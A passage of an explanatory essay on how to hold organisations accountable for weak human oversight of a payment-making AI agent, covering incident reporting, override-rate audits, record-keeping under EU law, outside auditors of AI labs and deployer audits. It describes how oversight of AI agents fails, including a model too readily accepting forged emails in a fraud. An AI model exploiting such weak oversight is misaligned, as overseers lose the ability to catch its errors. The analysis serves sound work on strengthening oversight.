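| Incident reports | Whether the same failure had happened before | In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. In the US, carmakers must report certain crashes, and the regulator publishes the data |

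The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover an agent that only makes payments, so the employer in this case may have no duty under the Act to keep any of these records.

Override rates become more useful alongside an audit of the AI's errors, because

catch rate ≤ share of outputs rejected / share of outputs that are wrong

Suppose an audit finds that 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, or about five a day, and the employee rejects about one payment a day. Even if every rejection is correct, she catches at most about a fifth of the errors. An employer that had both figures before the fraud would find it hard to argue that her approval was an adequate safeguard.

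A partial record can also be unfair to the reviewer. A log showing that she approved the payment after 20 seconds makes her look careless unless the investigator also sees her daily target. Employers should keep workload figures and records of staff complaints with the approval log.

Companies may have a legal reason to keep fewer records. The Product Liability Directive requires them to disclose relevant evidence they have, but it doesn't require them to create a log, so a company that never recorded viewing times has none to disclose. Courts could discourage this by treating missing records as the tribunal treated Air Canada's missing evidence, at least where a careful company would have kept the records.

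### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can look for problems before anyone has a claim. In December 2026, officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

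The accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient if they want to keep the work. Publishing the findings would let others judge how thorough the audits were.

Even a strict audit of a laboratory would cover only the last row of the table of parties. It might reveal that a model too readily treats forged emails as genuine, but not that an employer using the model gives its reviewer one minute per payment. Finding that would require an audit of the deployer. Michigan's state auditor did something like this when it examined how the state's unemployment agency explained its fraud accusations.

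### Making the organisation answer

Several proposals would hold the organisation responsible for its oversight, regardless of which employee gave approval. Green's proposal, described earlier, would require a government agency to justify its oversight before using an algorithm. An equivalent rule for cases where harm has already occurred would require the employer to show that its reviewer had enough time, information and authority, so the buyer would not have to prove that the reviewer lacked them.

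In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) gives another reason to look beyond the individual. She argues that good oversight depends on relationships between a system's users, its developers and the people its decisions affect. The employee would have been more likely to stop the fraud if she could have asked a colleague about the unfamiliar account, told the vendor about earlier missed warnings and phoned the seller. She can't arrange most of that herself, but her employer can.

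Many people worry that reviewers will stop trying if they never face consequences. Courts sanction lawyers personally for invented citations partly for this reason, and a lawyer usually has the time and authority to look up a case before signing. Other reviewers who have the means to check could be treated the same way. If the employee had been given the email, five minutes and a clear instruction to phone the seller, and had approved the payment without calling, her employer could fairly discipline her, but it would still owe the buyer €40,000.
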